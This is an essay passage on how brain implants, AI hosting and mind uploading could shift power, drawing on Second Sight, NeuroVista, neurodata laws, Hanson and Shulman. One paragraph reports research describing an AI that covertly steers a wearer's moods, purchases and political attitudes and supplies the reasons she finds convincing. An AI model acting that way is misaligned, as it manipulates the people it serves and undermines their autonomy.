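The lawyers' case is extreme because the total fees are fixed. If the implant also let each lawyer do twice the work, clients would get more legal help for their money, and some people who now go without a lawyer could hire one. Most technologies mix the two kinds of benefit. A telephone is worth more to its owner when other people have one, so she has a selfish reason to want telephones to spread.

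Buchanan and colleagues give examples of innovations that reduced inequality. Cheap calculators help people who are bad at arithmetic more than those who are good at it. Phone cameras let ordinary people record the police. Some drugs that improve thinking seem to work best for people who start with lower ability. If implants worked like this, wide access would narrow gaps, and governments might find them a better investment than some kinds of schooling.

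Prices of electronics also tend to fall, and companies that sell to the public want as many customers as possible. I think this reply is right about headsets and software, but weaker for surgery, which hasn't fallen in price the way computer chips have. It also concerns only eventual access, so it won't reassure someone who expects the first users to build a permanent lead in the meantime.

### A treaty to speed up diffusion

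Buchanan and colleagues propose an international body, the Global Institute for Justice in Innovation, to intervene when existing innovations are spreading too slowly. Its main power would be to authorise compulsory licences, which let other firms make a patented product without the patent holder's permission. They reject banning innovations that might increase inequality, because nobody can reliably predict which ones will, and because research banned in one country tends to move to another.

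The institute would first put an innovation on a watchlist and tell the maker privately. If access didn't improve, it would issue a public warning, and then begin the process of authorising licences. A licence would apply only in particular countries and for a limited time, perhaps one to ten years. The authors expect most of the effect to come from the threat of a licence, since a company could keep its patent by lowering its price.

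An assembly would have to approve each licence. In one version, its 32 members are eight rich countries, eight developing countries, eight charities and similar organisations, and eight innovating firms. Immediate action would need a large majority overall and a majority in three of the four groups, so the developing countries and charities could not approve it by themselves.

The hardest question is what to pay the patent holder. If the institute paid nothing, companies would stop developing products for poor countries, since it would be most likely to license those. If it paid the full monopoly value, it would need enormous sums and would reward the behaviour it was meant to discourage. The paper proposes a "fair price" between the two, which the institute would pay itself so that the cost wasn't added to the product's price. It acknowledges that theories of justice don't determine what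 the fair price should be.

The proposal addresses one obstacle, monopoly pricing. Patents on the cochlear implants of the 1980s expired long ago, yet hardly anyone in low-income countries has even an old design, so patents can't be the main barrier there. A licence wouldn't supply a surgeon, an audiologist or reliable electricity. A licence for a brain implant might also exclude the most valuable part, if that were an AI model the developer kept on its own computers. Giving someone a device also doesn't determine who controls it afterwards.

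The proposal is also slow. A watchlist, a private notice, a public warning and a vote could easily take five years. Whether that delay matters depends on how fast the leaders extend their lead.

### How a lead grows

In his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*, Buterin distinguishes growth that is proportional to size from growth with economies of scale. If a party with twice the resources of another makes exactly twice as much progress each year, the ratio between them stays the same. If it makes more than twice as much, because large organisations can do things that small ones can't, the ratio keeps rising and the largest party eventually dominates. Diffusion works against this, as employees change jobs, rivals copy products and ideas leak out.

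A small example shows how much the kind of growth matters. Two parties start at sizes 1.1 and 1, so the leader is 10 per cent ahead. In one case, each party grows at a rate equal to its size. In the other, the rate equals the square of its size, so a party twice as large grows four times as fast.

| Time | Proportional growth: sizes | Ratio | Squared growth: sizes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 and 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 and 1 | 1.1 |
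| 0.5 | 1.8 and 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.4 and 2 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 and 2.2 | 1.1 | 9.2 and 5 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 and 2.5 | 1.1 | 110 and 10 | 11 |

In the squared case, a party that starts at size *s* has size *s* / (1 − *st*) at time *t*. By time 0.9, a leader that starts at 1.1 has grown to 1.1 / 0.01, or 110, and a follower that starts at 1 has grown to 1 / 0.1, or 10. The two look almost level for more than half the period, and then the leader suddenly pulls away. A regulator who waited for clear evidence of a runaway lead would have little time left to act.

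The formula makes the leader infinitely large shortly after time 0.9. That is impossible, so real growth would have to slow before then as energy, materials or useful ideas ran short. The example is not a forecast, but it shows how economies of scale affect a small lead for as long as those economies last.

The follower might also copy the leader, and gain from this at a rate equal to twice the difference in their sizes. With proportional growth, the gap then steadily closes, as it would at any fixed rate of copying. With squared growth, the lead at first shrinks from 10 per cent to about 7.5, but it widens again once the follower reaches size 2, because the leader's economies of scale then outweigh the copying. By time 0.9 the leader is 2.3 times as large as the follower, compared with 11 times without copying. Copying at a fixed rate therefore delays the runaway but does not prevent it,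 which would require copying to speed up as the parties grew.

Faster growth also means that a delay of any given length leaves a country further behind. If a technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the leader's version is about 3.6 times better than that of a country 130 years behind. At 25 per cent a year, a lag of only 6 years produces a 3.8-fold gap. Delays could therefore keep shrinking, as they did between the spindle and the internet, while the gap in capability stayed the same or grew.

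### Whether enhanced people would compound

No one has evidence from enhanced people on whether an early lead lasts, because no implant yet makes a healthy person more capable. Current knowledge of implants suggests a one-off gain. Someone whose implant lets her communicate three times as fast as before doesn't get faster each year by using it. For her advantage to compound, she would have to use it to gain others, for example by earning more and buying better implants. Even that looks like proportional growth at best.

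History is mildly reassuring about squared growth, at least for countries. The rise in the income ratio from 1.9 to 7.2 was one of the largest divergences ever recorded, but it took 180 years, an increase of about 0.7 per cent a year. Incomes in the richest countries have grown at a fairly steady rate of about 2 per cent a year for over a century, without the acceleration that squared growth would produce. Britain industrialised first but was later overtaken. A lead can still matter without accelerating, since even this slow divergence was enough to let a few countries rule much of the world for generations.

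The best argument for economies of scale is probably that the number of possible collaborations grows faster than the size of a group. Ten people can form 45 pairs, while twenty can form 190. If implants made working together almost effortless, a larger network of enhanced people might grow disproportionately faster than a smaller one. This is speculative, since most pairs of people have no reason to collaborate. If larger networks did have this advantage, existing members would also have a reason to admit new ones, which would spread access, though perhaps only to people they found useful.

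Squared growth seems much more plausible for AI, because AI systems can help design better AI systems. The compounding advantage would then go to whoever owns the AI, with or without an implant. An integrated person would share in it only if she owned part of the system or couldn't be shut out of it. If an enhanced class did gain a dangerous lead, it may come less from getting implants early than from already owning the AI that the implants connect to.

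### Forcing control to spread

Buterin proposes forced diffusion to strengthen the counterforce. Governments already use mild versions. The European Union requires phones to use a common charging port, and California won't enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a rival. Compulsory licences are a stronger version. A government could go further and require implant makers to publish their designs or let any company connect its own AI to the implants.

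Forced sharing can weaken the incentive to develop a device. Suppose a company can spend $1 billion on developing an implant that has a one in five chance of working. It needs to earn at least $5 billion from a success to break even on average. If it expects to earn $6 billion with an ordinary patent, it will probably go ahead. If it expects forced sharing to cut that to $3 billion, it won't, and no one, rich or poor, will get the device. Public money could make up the difference, and Buchanan and colleagues suggest pairing compulsory licences with subsidies for this reason.

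China's purchase of cochlear implants suggests that companies will accept much lower prices than they first ask. But they had developed those implants long before the sale and could still charge more elsewhere. If every country paid the Chinese price, companies might well spend less on developing the next generation of implants.

Safety is the more serious objection. Some harms from an implant may take years to appear. If 1 per cent of wearers developed a serious problem after five years, a slow introduction to 100,000 people would harm 1,000 of them before anyone knew, while a rapid introduction to 500 million would harm 5 million. Shared designs would also reach governments that wanted to read or alter their citizens' thoughts, and shared AI models would reach the few people who want to kill as many others as they can. Buterin proposes building defences against that last danger first, which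 forced diffusion would not leave time for.

Common connectors, published safety data and the right to switch suppliers would weaken a leader's hold without giving anybody a new weapon. Sharing full designs for a device that writes to the brain is much riskier, and the case for doing so depends on how likely a runaway lead is. With proportional growth, a government can watch how prices and access develop and step in later, but with strong economies of scale it has to act while the leader is only slightly ahead and can still reasonably argue that there is no problem. To avoid having that argument once a company is ahead, a government that funds the research or approves the trials could require in advance that makers license their designs when they pass a certain share of the market. Companies would then know the rule before they invest.

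## Who controls a device once it is in the body

Licensing rules could help give everyone the same implant, but someone would still decide what it did. Wearers can have equal access while the supplier keeps control, as with the ten traders whose implants one company could switch off. If wearers were equal only as long as a supplier chose to treat them alike, Musk's billions of symbiotes would not limit that supplier's power.

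### From the electrode to the AI

An implant that connected a healthy person to a powerful AI would probably have four parts. Electrodes would record from neurons or stimulate them. A decoder, running on the implant or on a computer nearby, would turn the recordings into words or commands. The maker's servers would store data and send out updates. An AI model, perhaps on another company's computers, would receive the commands and reply. Unless a law or contract provided otherwise, control would look roughly like this:

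| Part | Who can read the data | Who can change it | Who sets the price | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | Maker, clinic | Maker, surgeon | Maker, hospital | Maker, surgeon |
| Decoder | Maker | Maker | Maker | Maker |
| Servers | Maker, hosting company, courts | Maker | Maker | Maker, hosting company, government |
| AI model | AI developer, courts | AI developer | AI developer | AI developer, government |

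The wearer can stop using the device, but that may mean losing her speech or her job. Makers could give her more control, for instance by running the decoder on a computer in her home, so that a fault at the company's servers wouldn't silence her. But brain signals shift over time, so somebody has to keep the decoder calibrated. A company could put pressure on a wearer by stopping the updates and letting errors build up, without switching anything off.

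Pricing is still undecided. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) mentions fears of "app stores" for the brain and monthly subscriptions. In LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?*, the legal scholar Nita Farahany says companies are choosing between selling subscriptions, selling expensive devices, and selling cheap devices and making money from the data. Cheap devices would do the most for equal access, but they might well leave wearers with the least control.

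Many parties may be able to read the data a device collects. Synchron, which makes an implant that sits in a blood vessel, sees its devices as a way to collect brain data from whole populations and train AI on it, according to Bublitz and colleagues. In a 2024 study, the Neurorights Foundation found that two thirds of the neurotechnology companies it surveyed allowed themselves to share data with third parties. dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026) reports a UN warning that recordings from a gaming headset could one day be used in court as evidence against the person who wore it.

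Changes to the AI could be the hardest for a wearer to notice. *The Ethics of Thinking with Machines* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI that stimulates the brain to shift someone's moods, purchases or political attitudes. The paper adds that people often decide first and find their reasons afterwards. If the AI learned which reasons a person finds convincing, it might supply those too, and she couldn't tell by introspection whether a choice had been hers. No current device comes close to doing this.

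Bublitz and colleagues appeal to the principle that nobody can own another person's body or any part of it, which lawyers trace to the abolition of slavery. They want it to cover implants and the AI that runs them. This seems right for the electrodes, and it would stop a company from repossessing them. But someone who owned the electrodes in her head would still depend on a decoder she couldn't repair and servers she couldn't access.

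### Second Sight

The Argus II, made by the Californian company Second Sight, gave some sight to people blinded by the inherited disease retinitis pigmentosa. *Visual–tactile shape perception in Argus II Participants* explains that a camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processor on the user's belt. The processor converted the video into instructions for stimulating the retina and sent them through a coil on the glasses to a grid of 60 electrodes in the eye. Users saw patterns of light and dark. According to *Brain-computer interface commercialization*, one user could make out the stripes of a crosswalk again.

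European regulators approved Second Sight's bionic eye in 2011, and American regulators approved it in 2013. It cost about $150,000, not including surgery. According to Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds*, more than 350 people had received one by the time the company began phasing it out in 2019. In 2020 Second Sight nearly ran out of money, laid off most of its staff and paused technical support. When one user called about an upgrade, his contact told him that the staff had all just lost their jobs and that he wouldn't be getting it.

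In 2022 the company merged with Nano Precision Medical, whose shareholders got 77 per cent of the combined firm, and weight-loss implants became the main business. MedTech Dive reports that Cortigent, the unit that kept the vision technology, had only seven employees and acknowledged that the layoffs had made it harder to support existing users. The merged firm announced in 2025 that it would spin Cortigent off. By August 2026 the technology seemed to be heading for another owner, according to *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (Koff, 2026). The technology's later owners were interested mainly in Orion, a newer implant that stimulates the brain directly. The Argus II is no longer in production, and *An update on visual prosthesis* describes the repairs and upgrades available to its remaining users as minimal.

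Some users would have lost their sight even if support had continued, since the same review reports that the device lasted only about five years in studies. Science Friday reports that Barbara Campbell's implant beeped and shut down after four years, as she changed trains in the New York subway. But once support ended, faults that a technician might have fixed became permanent. If a tenth of the working devices failed each year and nobody could repair them, fewer than half would still work after seven years.

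Second Sight's users were in a weak position because they couldn't get repairs anywhere else. Nobody at the company used this dependence to make them do anything, but if a company that is doing well set new terms, users in the same position could hardly refuse them.

### The NeuroVista trial

NeuroVista tested an implant that warned people with epilepsy when a seizure was likely. The trial enrolled 15 people in Australia who had two to twelve seizures a month, according to the Star-Telegram. Electrodes on the brain's surface sent recordings to a handheld unit, which showed the current risk with coloured lights. The forecasts were good enough to switch on for ten of the 15.

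Rita Leggett joined in 2010, at 49. With the warnings she could cook and bathe safely, and she felt able to make plans. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six participants for *Embodiment and Estrangement*. Leggett, who appears in the paper as Patient 6, said of the device that "it became me". Another participant's experience was at the opposite extreme.

By 2013 NeuroVista had spent $70 million and could not find more investors. It closed, and Leggett's neurologist told her the implant would have to come out. She and her husband tried to buy it, and considered remortgaging their house. Doctors let her keep it for as long as they could, and she was the last participant to give it up. She later showed interest in joining other trials, but a stroke has probably ruled that out. Mark Cook, the neurologist who led the study, later founded a company whose less invasive device records from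 beneath the scalp.

MIT Technology Review said in a headline that the implant had been removed against her will, but she did consent to the operation. Refusing would have been dangerous because no company would have been there to help her if a battery had run down, a lead had broken or the site had become infected. She could choose between an unsupported implant and none, but she wanted a supported one.

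The philosophers Cassinadri and Ienca argue that removing an implant from someone who wants to keep it violates that person's rights to mental integrity and psychological continuity. *Consent in flux* describes their view and Bublitz's reply that existing rights can address many of these concerns. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of the research, finds growing doubt that current law is adequate for removals. But even with a right to refuse removal, Leggett would have needed someone with both the money and the duty to maintain her implant. Otherwise she would have been in the same position as Second Sight's users, with hardware in her body and nobody to maintain it.

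A support fund would have cost money, but not an absurd amount. If supporting each of 350 Argus II users cost $5,000 a year, ten years of support would come to $17.5 million, or $50,000 a person, which would have added a third to the price of the device.

### Outsiders who break in

Anyone who gets through a device's security gains some of the maker's control over it. In 2018, researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven reported that they had worked out the wireless protocol of a neurostimulator already in use in patients. The protocol didn't encrypt messages or check who had sent them. The same year, the security firm Kaspersky and researchers at Oxford found a serious flaw in an online platform that surgical teams used to manage such implants. Nobody has publicly documented a criminal attack on a patient through a brain implant, and the KU Leuven researchers' attacks worked only at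 short range.

Connecting implants to the internet would make them easier to attack from a distance, and an intruder who took over a maker's update system might reach every wearer at once. Since 2023, companies seeking American approval for a connected medical device have had to show how they will fix security flaws. That requirement helps only while the company exists, because nobody is left to write the fixes after a failure like Second Sight's.

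Some people may not want security controls on their implants. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* asks whether states should allow the sale of devices without them to people who hope to merge with machines. Someone who takes over another person's implant might use that person to harm others, which weakens the case for letting buyers choose.

### An AI in somebody else's data centre

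Even a secure, well-supported implant would leave its wearer dependent on whoever ran the AI. Sam Altman has argued for this arrangement. *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an October 2026 interview in which he said it would be "quite terrible" from a global point of view if everyone kept scarce memory chips in their own computers. He would rather have the chips in data centres, where they would rarely sit idle.

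Altman's point about efficiency is sound. A home computer that runs AI for an hour a day is in use about 4 per cent of the time. The same memory would do 14 times as much work in a data centre that kept it busy 60 per cent of the time. But the data centre's operator could also raise the price, alter the model or cut people off. Altman runs one of the largest operators and co-founded Merge Labs, so his remarks suggest what kind of AI he expects people to merge with.

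*All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, July 2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety, was prompted by a discussion with Altman but reaches a different view. It compares today's AI to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which California hobbyists set out to replace with small, cheap machines that anyone could own. AI has moved in the opposite direction, because developers make it more capable by using more computing, data and power. The essay warns that a few parties might capture all the value as a result, but holds that this is a choice and that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence".

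Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best evidence that people can avoid this dependence. The developer can't alter a downloaded copy, charge more for it or take it back. The strongest open-weight models come from China and are some months behind the leading closed models. How much this lag matters depends on what the wearer uses the model for. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a model six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. That would be a serious handicap for a wearer competing against other traders, but would make little difference to one who needs attempted speech turned into text.

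Size is a bigger obstacle to running open models at home. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they take up about 336 gigabytes, while an ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. But a wearer doesn't need to own the computer. Many companies, universities or cooperatives can host the same open model, and if one host treats her badly, she can move to another and keep the AI she is used to. Shared hosting would also address Altman's point about idle chips. The arrangement works only as long as somebody keeps releasing strong models and the implant's maker lets her connect to them.

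### Employers, armies and states

Wearers have even less say if someone else made them adopt the device. The documented workplace cases all involve headsets, caps or earbuds. LAist reports that mining and trucking firms use SmartCap headbands to detect fatigue. It also says that a Chinese electricity company has reportedly sent workers home or taken them off critical posts when sensors in their hats gave a warning. Emotiv, which makes earbuds that record brain activity, says that Dell used its technology to schedule breaks, SAP to personalise training and the property company JLL to study office layouts. Emotiv calls these experiments and says it opposes coercive surveillance.

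Alexander Kies, who studies such devices at RWTH Aachen University, told LAist he expects employers to focus first on preventing fatigue and then use the data for management decisions. Farahany fears workers will avoid even thinking about joining a union. She also says keystrokes and heart rates currently reveal more about workers than brain data does, so most of the danger would come from better devices.

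Workers could feel pressure to get an implant even if their employers never mentioned it. Bublitz and colleagues compare this pressure to doping in sport, where athletes take risks because their rivals do. A lawyer would feel it if her colleagues had all doubled their output with implants.

Soldiers have less freedom than civilians to refuse a device. In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded six teams to build interfaces that able-bodied troops could use without surgery, for tasks such as controlling swarms of drones. These were research projects, and no army is known to require such a device. But during the 1991 Gulf War, American regulators let the Pentagon give troops, without their informed consent, a drug meant to protect them from nerve gas.

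China has the most ambitious published policy. In 2025 seven government bodies set out a plan for technical breakthroughs in brain-computer interfaces by 2027 and two or three world-leading companies by 2030. Most of it concerns medicine and manufacturing, but it also encourages devices that monitor workers in dangerous industries such as mining and nuclear power. The plan doesn't compel anyone to wear one. But it makes the state funder, regulator, buyer and, through state-owned firms, employer, so a worker who objected would have few independent places to complain. This is still far from the dictatorship Rafferty fears, in which the state reads people's thoughts.

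### Laws about brain data

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity, and information drawn from it, in its constitution. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, then sued Emotiv over a headset he had bought. He complained that the company kept his recordings and that he couldn't access them without a paid account. In August 2023 the Supreme Court told the authorities to assess the device and ordered Emotiv to delete his data, which still left him unable to use it on his own terms.

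The laws American states have passed on neurotechnology are mostly privacy laws. Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont had passed them by July 2026, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. Delaware's governor signed a sixth in September, according to the governor's *Legislative Advisories #57* (2026). From January 2027, companies there will need people's consent to process neural data, which comes from measuring nervous system activity. The bills that Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) surveys also mainly require consent and disclosure.

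Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, objects that many of these laws define neural data too narrowly, and that companies can learn a great deal about a mind from other data. Delaware's law partly addresses this by also covering inferences that companies use to reveal something sensitive (Delaware News, *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*). The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) argues for regulating data by its use rather than its source. A California bill would have done some of this for brain-computer interfaces by requiring companies to use the data only for the purpose they collected it for and then delete it, but the bill failed in February 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB44*).

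Apart from Vermont's, these state laws govern who may read brain data and how they may use it. A company could obey all of those laws and still raise its prices, refuse to connect a rival's AI, release an update that made the device worse, or go bankrupt. Those laws would have done almost nothing for Second Sight's users, whose implants sent signals into the eye and collected little neural data that anyone could misuse. Consent is also a weak protection for someone who needs an implant to speak, because she will agree to nearly any terms that keep it working.

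California's AB 1883 bans employers from using surveillance tools that collect workers' neural data, starting in January 2027. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). While the bill was still in the legislature, LAist described an exception for safety. Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) suggests that the version lawmakers passed allows safety tools only if they don't collect neural data, in which case fatigue headbands would be illegal. The penalty is at most $500 per violation. The law wouldn't help a worker who bought her own implant to keep up with her colleagues.

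Two measures come closer to addressing control but can't yet be enforced. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights* (2026) recognises a right to change one's mind about neurotechnology and a right to protection from unauthorised changes to one's personality. It contains no definitions or penalties, and an advisory council has until January 2027 to suggest some. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology that urges governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought. It isn't binding, so its protections depend on what governments choose to write into their own laws.

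In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices but can't directly regulate medical devices, which is the job of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. The FDA judges whether a device is safe and effective, but it doesn't make the company guarantee support for as long as the patient lives. A federal privacy law would probably leave the same gap. Such a law is very unlikely this year, according to Quinlan (2026) in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*.

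Bublitz and colleagues would go further and keep non-medical implants off the market until researchers can test their effects on the mind. A moratorium would remove most of the pressure on healthy workers, since they would have nothing to buy, but it would not help patients, who are the only people with brain implants now. Bublitz and colleagues acknowledge that if companies had to pay for the testing, small firms might drop out and leave the market to a few large ones.

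### Open hardware and the right to repair

Open designs and a right to repair would shift control more directly than privacy law does. In 2022, Colorado passed a law requiring manufacturers to give owners of powered wheelchairs the parts, tools and software they need for repairs. A similar law for implants would have worked fairly well for the Argus II, because its processor and glasses were outside the body and a competent workshop could have replaced them. A workshop could not replace electrodes in a brain.

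People with diabetes have shown that open software can run a medical device safely. From about 2015, some of them built systems that read a glucose sensor and adjusted an insulin pump automatically, and published the code. The patients controlled the software, and no company could withdraw it. In a 2022 randomised trial of 97 people, those using an open-source system spent about 14 percentage points more of their time at healthy glucose levels than those using ordinary pumps and sensors.

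However, many early users controlled their old insulin pumps through a security weakness, since the pumps accepted wireless commands from anyone. In 2019 the manufacturer recalled such pumps because an attacker could have sent them commands too. A brain implant with the same weakness would be frightening. It would be better for the wearer to hold a digital key, so that she could authorise a repairer, a new decoder or a different AI, and nobody could change the device without her. She would need a backup in case she lost the key or became too ill to use it, and whoever held the backup would have some power over her.

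Open designs also need enough people to maintain them. Millions of people have diabetes, and some are programmers. Second Sight had 350 users in several countries, all with severely impaired sight, so published designs might have sat unused without money to pay engineers. Even an open implant design would not give the wearer a say over a closed AI that the implant connects to. For that, wearers would need a right to connect other models, or the kind of forced diffusion that Buterin proposes.

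Regulators could make companies deposit their designs and software with a third party, who would release them if support ended. They could also make companies pay into a support fund for each device sold. Both rules would have to apply from the first sale, because a failing company has no money for a fund and may already have pledged its designs to creditors.

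## What copying minds would do to the distribution of power

Uploading is the far end of human-machine integration. An upload would run entirely on a computer, so whoever controlled the computer could pause, change or delete her, whereas someone whose implant fails still has her own brain. The controller could also copy her, which no implant allows. Copying could upset any balance of power that depends on how many people are on each side. It could undermine the rule of one vote per person, which works partly because it takes eighteen years to produce another voter.

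### What an upload would require

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into three parts. Researchers would have to record what the neurons do in a living brain, map how they connect, and use both to build a model that runs in a real or virtual body. With present methods, the mapping destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

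The model would also have to reproduce the processes inside the brain that cause the person's behaviour. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it does this, and a simulation if it merely matches the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or recognise that it was missing.

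The largest complete brain map so far is of a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map contains 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many. At the same rate, mapping one would take more than 20 million years of labour.

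AI is quickly lowering the cost of mapping brains. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm brain to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and the neurons of mammals are harder to trace.

Brain simulations are much larger than brain maps, because researchers can fill in wiring that nobody has seen. The Allen Institute and its Japanese partners simulated a mouse's whole cortex in 2025, with almost ten million neurons. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 86 billion simulated neurons with 100 trillion connections, about as many as a person has. They generated the connections to fit brain scans, which are too coarse to show individual connections, so the simulation isn't a copy of anybody's brain. Running it took about four fifths of a giant supercomputer in Shenzhen.

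The nearest thing to an uploaded animal is probably a virtual fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how a model of about 140,000 neurons, based on a real fly's wiring, steers a simulated body towards food and stops to clean off imaginary dust. The company acknowledges that learning and hormones are largely missing, and that separately trained software moves the legs.

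Nobody has yet recorded every pulse from nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain, and researchers don't know which biological details an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on the problem. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a new plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, but reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A human upload therefore seems a long way off unless AI does most of the remaining work.

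### Copying a worker until her wage falls

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson asked what would happen if people could make uploads before they could build human-level AI. He later developed his answer into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which an "em" is an emulated person.

His main example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would have all her skills but would need to find her own work. The lawyer agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living. A lender can pay for the copy's computer and collect repayments from her wages. Both lawyers can then consider the same offer. If even a few lawyers accept such offers, copying continues until the wage for contract law falls to about the lowest that any of them will accept. Many human lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of the lawyers still working are copies of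 one woman.

Wages could keep falling after that. People willing to work for very little would make the most copies, so most uploads would soon share that willingness, and wages would approach the cost of running a copy. The earliest uploads would also have a head start in experience and reputation. Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job.

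Suppose that when there are *n* copies of the lawyer, each earns 100/√*n* dollars an hour, and that running a copy costs $1 an hour. One lawyer earns $100, four earn $50 each and a hundred earn $10 each. Another copy can cover her running cost as long as the wage is above $1. The wage falls to $1 when there are 10,000 copies, so copying stops there.

The 10,000 copies together earn $10,000 an hour and spend all of it on computing. The original lawyer earns no more than the others. If the owners of the computers compete, they only cover their costs. Most of the benefit goes to clients, who now pay $1 for work that used to cost $100. The copies gain their existence, which Hanson counts as a benefit because they would have agreed to it. Human lawyers do worst, since they can't live on $1 an hour.

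The outcome changes if somebody can limit the number of copies. With 2,500 copies, each earns $2, so together they earn $5,000 and need $2,500 for computing. The remaining $2,500 is the largest surplus that any number of copies could produce. Who receives it depends on who sets the limit:

| Who limits copying | Copies | Hourly wage | What each copy pays | Who keeps the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
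| Nobody | 10,000 | $1 | $1 for computing | There is none |
| The copies jointly | 2,500 | $2 | $1 for computing | The copies, $1 each |
| The original lawyer | 2,500 | $2 | $1 for computing, $1 to her | The original, $2,500 |
| A sole owner of the computers | 2,500 | $2 | $2 for computing | The owner, $2,500 |
| A government | 2,500 | $2 | $1 for computing, $1 in tax | The public, $2,500 |

The limit is the same in the last four cases, but power ends up in very different places. The original lawyer's position is fragile, because if one equally good lawyer lets people copy him freely, the wage falls to $1 anyway. Hanson expected some families of copies to centralise their decisions about copying to keep prices up, but he also thought that a thief who stole one copy might run millions more as slaves. A firm that owned most of the computers would be harder to get around, because every copy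 has to run somewhere.

Hanson was optimistic about people who never upload. He argued that total wealth would rise, so anyone who owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. That could be true of investors, but many people own little besides their ability to work. He suggested taxing uploads and copies to compensate the losers, rather than banning them, though he noted that the tax would take money from poor copies and give it to relatively rich humans.

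Even well-compensated humans would have nothing to withhold if the payments stopped, because copies would do nearly all the work. A single copy who went on strike would achieve nothing either, since her employer could start another from a saved file. If all 10,000 copies stopped at once, they would have a great deal of leverage, and copies might be unusually good at acting together.

### Copies that can trust one another

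Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members were each ready to die for the group's aims. One advantage of such a group would be productivity, because an employer could save a worker at her most alert, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy when she finished. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take under an hour.

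Few people would agree to be deleted after living for an hour, but an employer would need only a few, since he could copy them. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Someone who held that view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

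Trust matters more for the distribution of power because officials can refuse a ruler's orders. A ruler could test one uploaded official exhaustively, stage chances for her to betray him, and inspect the software she ran on. He could then make a thousand copies from the same saved state. Experience might gradually change their loyalties, so he would replace each with a fresh copy before that happened. Shulman describes an army, a police force and a civil service staffed this way, perhaps with a separate copy to watch each of the other residents.

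Suppose a ruler orders a massacre that needs the cooperation of 1,000 officials, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they are different people who decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.004 per cent. If they are copies who all decide alike, it is 99 per cent. The ruler still runs a 1 per cent risk that they all expose it at once, but many dictators would accept that.

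Shulman thinks the result need not be tyranny, because the same copies could enforce a liberal constitution. Two hostile countries could send joint teams of copies to inspect each other's weapons, regularly resetting them to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't take secrets home. Copies would thus make large organisations more reliable, whatever their purpose, and much would depend on who built the first such organisation.

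He expects competition between countries to spread superorganisms. If an economy of uploads doubled every few weeks, a country that banned superorganisms could soon fall far behind one that allowed them. Superorganisms might also take greater risks in war. Ordinary people would be horrified by a surprise attack that destroyed the enemy but killed 90 per cent of their own population, whereas a superorganism could treat those losses as routine and replace the dead with new copies. He concludes that only some kind of global authority could prevent such groups from becoming dominant.

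Copying minds is a serious problem for the idea that many equals would hold one another in check, because it assumes that a would-be ruler has to win other people over. Somebody who can copy herself doesn't have to recruit allies, and her copies can start out with the same plan. They would still need computers to run on, so copying wouldn't immediately make a poor person powerful. But in the worked example each copy earns enough to cover her own running costs, so the group could grow without a rich backer.

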